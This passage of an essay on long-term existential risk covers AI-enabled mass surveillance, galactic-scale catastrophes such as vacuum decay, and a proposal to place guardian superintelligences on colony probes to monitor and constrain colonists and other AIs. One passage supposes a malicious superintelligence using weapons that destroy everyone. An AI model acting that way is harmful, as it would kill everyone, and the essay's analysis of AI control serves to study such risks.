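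He also thinks that halting technology altogether is hopeless, although slowing particular dangerous inventions may be worthwhile. That leaves far better policing and global government. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors for signs of an attack. This system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Obedient AI would be very useful for this because it could watch everyone without getting tired or taking bribes. But whoever gave the system its orders could use it to find political opponents as easily as terrorists, so using it to protect Alder from its cults would increase the danger from its rulers.

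Governments might be able to relax such measures once someone invents a defence. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, as Tabarrok hopes, technological maturity would eventually allow this. But Bostrom leaves open the possibility that destruction has the advantage "even at technological maturity". If no defence is possible against some easily made weapon, the world remains vulnerable for as long as people know how to make it.

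### Threats to a whole galaxy

Space colonies protect a civilisation from disasters that stay on one planet. But Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that they make disasters that spread through the galaxy more likely, because every independent colony is another place where someone could start one. Stone's examples include self-replicating weapons that travel between stars and hypothetical "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact.

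Stone also thinks that superintelligence may always be an existential risk, even if somebody has solved alignment elsewhere. Stone expects that at the limits of technology, destructive power will eventually overcome any defence. A malicious superintelligence with no wish to survive could then use weapons that would kill it along with everyone else, and a benevolent one might be unable to stop it.

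The argument relies on very small chances adding up. Suppose a billion star systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting a catastrophe that nobody can contain. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent in the first century and over 99.99 per cent within ten centuries.

That calculation assumes that the systems act independently and that their chances of starting a catastrophe don't fall over time. If every system ran the same well-chosen AI, perhaps none would ever start one. The calculation also assumes that nobody can contain the disaster. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks that civilisations could defend themselves against most of the threats, including the self-replicating weapons, and that the rest depend on shaky physics.

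Vacuum decay is the hardest case for this reply. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. If something pushed a small region into a lower state, a bubble of that state would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder argues that space is probably not in its lowest state, but that even a galactic civilisation probably could not trigger the decay. The energy required might be less than a kilojoule, but the particles would have to be arranged in a way that looks almost impossible to achieve.

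Binder still puts the chance that someone could do it at about 25 per cent. He gives a 10 per cent chance to methods that exploit the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and 16 per cent to methods that depend on unknown physics of gravity. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.90 × 0.84,

or about 24 per cent.

Other physicists' views vary widely. *Vacuum Decay* reports a survey in which 20 of them gave an average chance of 46 per cent that decay is physically possible, and an average chance of 19 per cent that, if it is, arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it. On the second question, 11 answered zero and five answered between 90 and 100 per cent. Some argued that the violent early universe would already have triggered any possible decay, while others thought a determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow.

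If vacuum decay is possible, a single colony with an obedient superintelligence could trigger it and destroy most of what a mature civilisation had built. The bubble would never reach some of the most distant galaxies because the universe is expanding, but losing nearly everything would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

### A guardian on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought published a proposal for preventing such disasters. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a guardian superintelligence to stop the colony from seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists could otherwise live as they liked. The proposal develops a passing suggestion in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group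 wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The guardians have to travel with the colonists because distance makes punishment useless. If a colony conquered a neighbouring galaxy, others might not find out for millions of years. Historically, empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. So each guardian would need to be the strongest power in its own star system. It would monitor large industrial sites and any new superintelligences, and let no dangerous probe leave without another guardian on board. The first guardians would have to go with the first probes capable of doing serious harm, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower a guardian that arrived later.

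The researchers want the expected number of guardian failures, across all colonies and the entire future, to be well below one. With billions of colonies, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per guardian would be too high.

Identical guardians might also share a fault, just like colonies that all run the same AI. The researchers suggest using different designs but acknowledge a drawback. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous hidden flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs is flawed is about 10 per cent. Variety therefore makes things worse if a single rogue colony can destroy all the others.

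The plan depends on a demanding form of the broad reading. Its designers must be able to give a superintelligence a narrow, exact aim, prove that they have done so, and make the aim last for perhaps billions of years. Forethought's researchers expect that provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit will probably be possible one day. They call this a "crux" and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow rules. That seems right, because an unreliable guardian with power over a whole star system could be worse than none.

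A guardian would also have to judge AIs other people had built. No program can correctly sort every possible AI into safe and unsafe, so a strict guardian would have to ban any powerful design it could not verify, and the colonists would have to do without some harmless ones.

Even with perfect guardians, people would need to write the rules. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the supplement treats defining torture and slavery as a hard problem that might require considerable reflection by an advanced superintelligence. The definitions depend partly on what counts as a bad experience, which philosophers have not settled. Overly broad rules could permanently block moral progress, and overly narrow rules would leave gaps for clever colonists to exploit. Forethought suggests letting people vote to update the rules, but leaves open who should vote and how.

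People would also have to agree to the plan before anyone left. One group that launched a capable probe without a guardian could defeat the plan for everyone. The researchers think people will probably, though not certainly, see the danger in time. They suggest it may be best to delay settlement until civilisation is close to technological maturity, so that the designers know which dangers the guardians must prevent. On this plan, a nearly mature civilisation would still have to make itself safe.

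Alder would need much the same things even if its people never left home. Whoever controls the most powerful AIs must have decent aims, or other people must be able to stop them. Someone must be able to correct a mistaken aim after an AI has started to act on it. Rivals need agreements that each side can check, and where attack beats defence, someone has to prevent attacks before they begin. These conditions must be met before the capabilities that make them necessary have spread too far. Knowing how to choose an AI's aims would make most of them easier to meet, but people could have that knowledge and still meet none of them.
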